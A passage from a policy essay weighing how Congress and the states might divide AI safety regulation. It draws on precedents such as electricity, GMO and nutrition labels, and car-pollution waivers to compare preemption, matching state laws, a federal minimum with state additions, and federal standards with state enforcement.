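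Less than a month after Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect in 2016, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that replaced it. If Congress can override an unreasonable state that quickly, it has less need to preempt laws nobody has written yet. Congress may act more slowly on AI, though, since it has argued about preempting state AI laws since 2025 without passing anything.

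In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) draws a similar lesson from electricity. Cities regulated it until states began taking over in 1907. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress took charge of interstate transmission and wholesale power but left retail sales to the states. Nobody could have drawn that line sensibly a few years after the first homes had electric light. He therefore wants Congress to preempt narrow, well-understood categories of state law, match each one to a federal policy, and revisit the arrangement often. He argued that even a three-year ban might be too long, since ChatGPT didn't exist three years earlier.

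This is why Bullock could praise the federal half of the Great American AI Act and still oppose the draft as too broad. For example, the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. States probably couldn't have avoided this by rewording their laws as rules on sales. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to let California avoid federal control of slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from animals that couldn't walk.

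His larger worry was that preemption would block laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as models became more dangerous. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a preemptive federal statute might leave the country with its 2026 rules for a long time. He would accept a one-for-one trade in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports replaced state rules on the same subjects.

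The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause comes close to that trade, but states still couldn't add to the federal duties if they became outdated.

### Ways to share the work

Several proposals would give the federal government the jobs it does best without making catastrophic AI risk exclusively federal. The table shows how far each would solve the states' problems, assuming Congress pays for the federal part.

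| Proposal | Technical staff | Secret information | Rulemaking | Effects across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lead, with state laws as a stopgap | Solved | Solved | Solved | Mostly solved |
| Matching state laws | Not solved | Not solved | Partly solved | Partly solved |
| Federal minimum with state additions | Solved for the minimum | Solved for federal tests | Solved for the minimum | Partly solved |
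| Federal standards with state enforcement | Partly solved | Partly solved | Solved | Mostly solved |

David Beier, a former domestic policy adviser to Vice President Al Gore, proposes giving the federal government the "predominant role" in cybersecurity and in preventing biological and chemical attacks in The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*. He calls SB 53 a good start because it is legally binding, but sees it as a stopgap. Under his proposal, states would permanently keep their power over the electricity and water that data centers use, and over ordinary lawsuits for negligence and fraud.

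Beier's plan answers the capacity objection most completely, but only after Congress acts. He insists that the federal rules must be binding, because voluntary standards work only when companies fear regulation. By that test, the 2026 testing program is no replacement for state law. His plan would also give the federal government more authority than it has now, since it makes water systems and the electric grid federal responsibilities, and states currently do much of the regulating in both areas.

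OpenAI's plan could start without help from Congress. States would copy one another's laws on safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and avoid the extra provisions that Lehane calls "policy creep". OpenAI has an interest in keeping the rules light and uniform, but matching laws would reduce the risk of conflicting duties, and later states could borrow text that had already worked. Matching laws would not give any state better scientists or access to secret information. Lehane accepts this, which is why he also wants federal experts to lead the testing. Identical laws would also share flaws, including the lack of any good way to reject a useless safety framework.

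A federal minimum with state additions, the approach in the revised FRONTIER Act, deals better with weak or outdated federal rules. Federal experts could define the dangerous capabilities and the tests, and Illinois could still demand stricter audits. But several states might add conflicting duties. Congress limited this risk for car pollution by letting only California seek waivers to set its own standards. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, carmakers adapted to two sets of rules but not to more. In 2025, however, Congress and President Trump revoked several of California's waivers. For AI, a federal agency could instead rule quickly on each disputed addition, as federal energy regulators do for the electric grid.

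Federal standards with state enforcement would give companies more certainty. Nutrition labels work this way. In the late 1980s, many states were considering their own labels, and food companies asked Congress for a national rule. State leaders feared that it would bring weak standards and distant enforcement, so Congress set strict standards that states could enforce but not change. Under a similar AI law, a state attorney general could sue a developer for breaking federal rules even if the commerce secretary had lost interest, which is an advantage given the center's unstable year.

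That arrangement would still leave states dependent on federal standards. If the Commerce Department set weak ones, state lawyers could enforce only those. They would also need federal help to prove a technical violation, and under *Murphy v. NCAA* Congress couldn't force them to bring cases. The arrangement would help with a shortage of people to write rules, but it would work poorly if the federal government didn't want to regulate.

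Congress could reduce that danger by letting state rules stand until the federal ones are working. Federal workplace safety law does something similar by letting states regulate hazards that no federal standard covers. An AI statute could end Illinois's audit requirement when federally licensed auditors start work, rather than when the president signs the bill.
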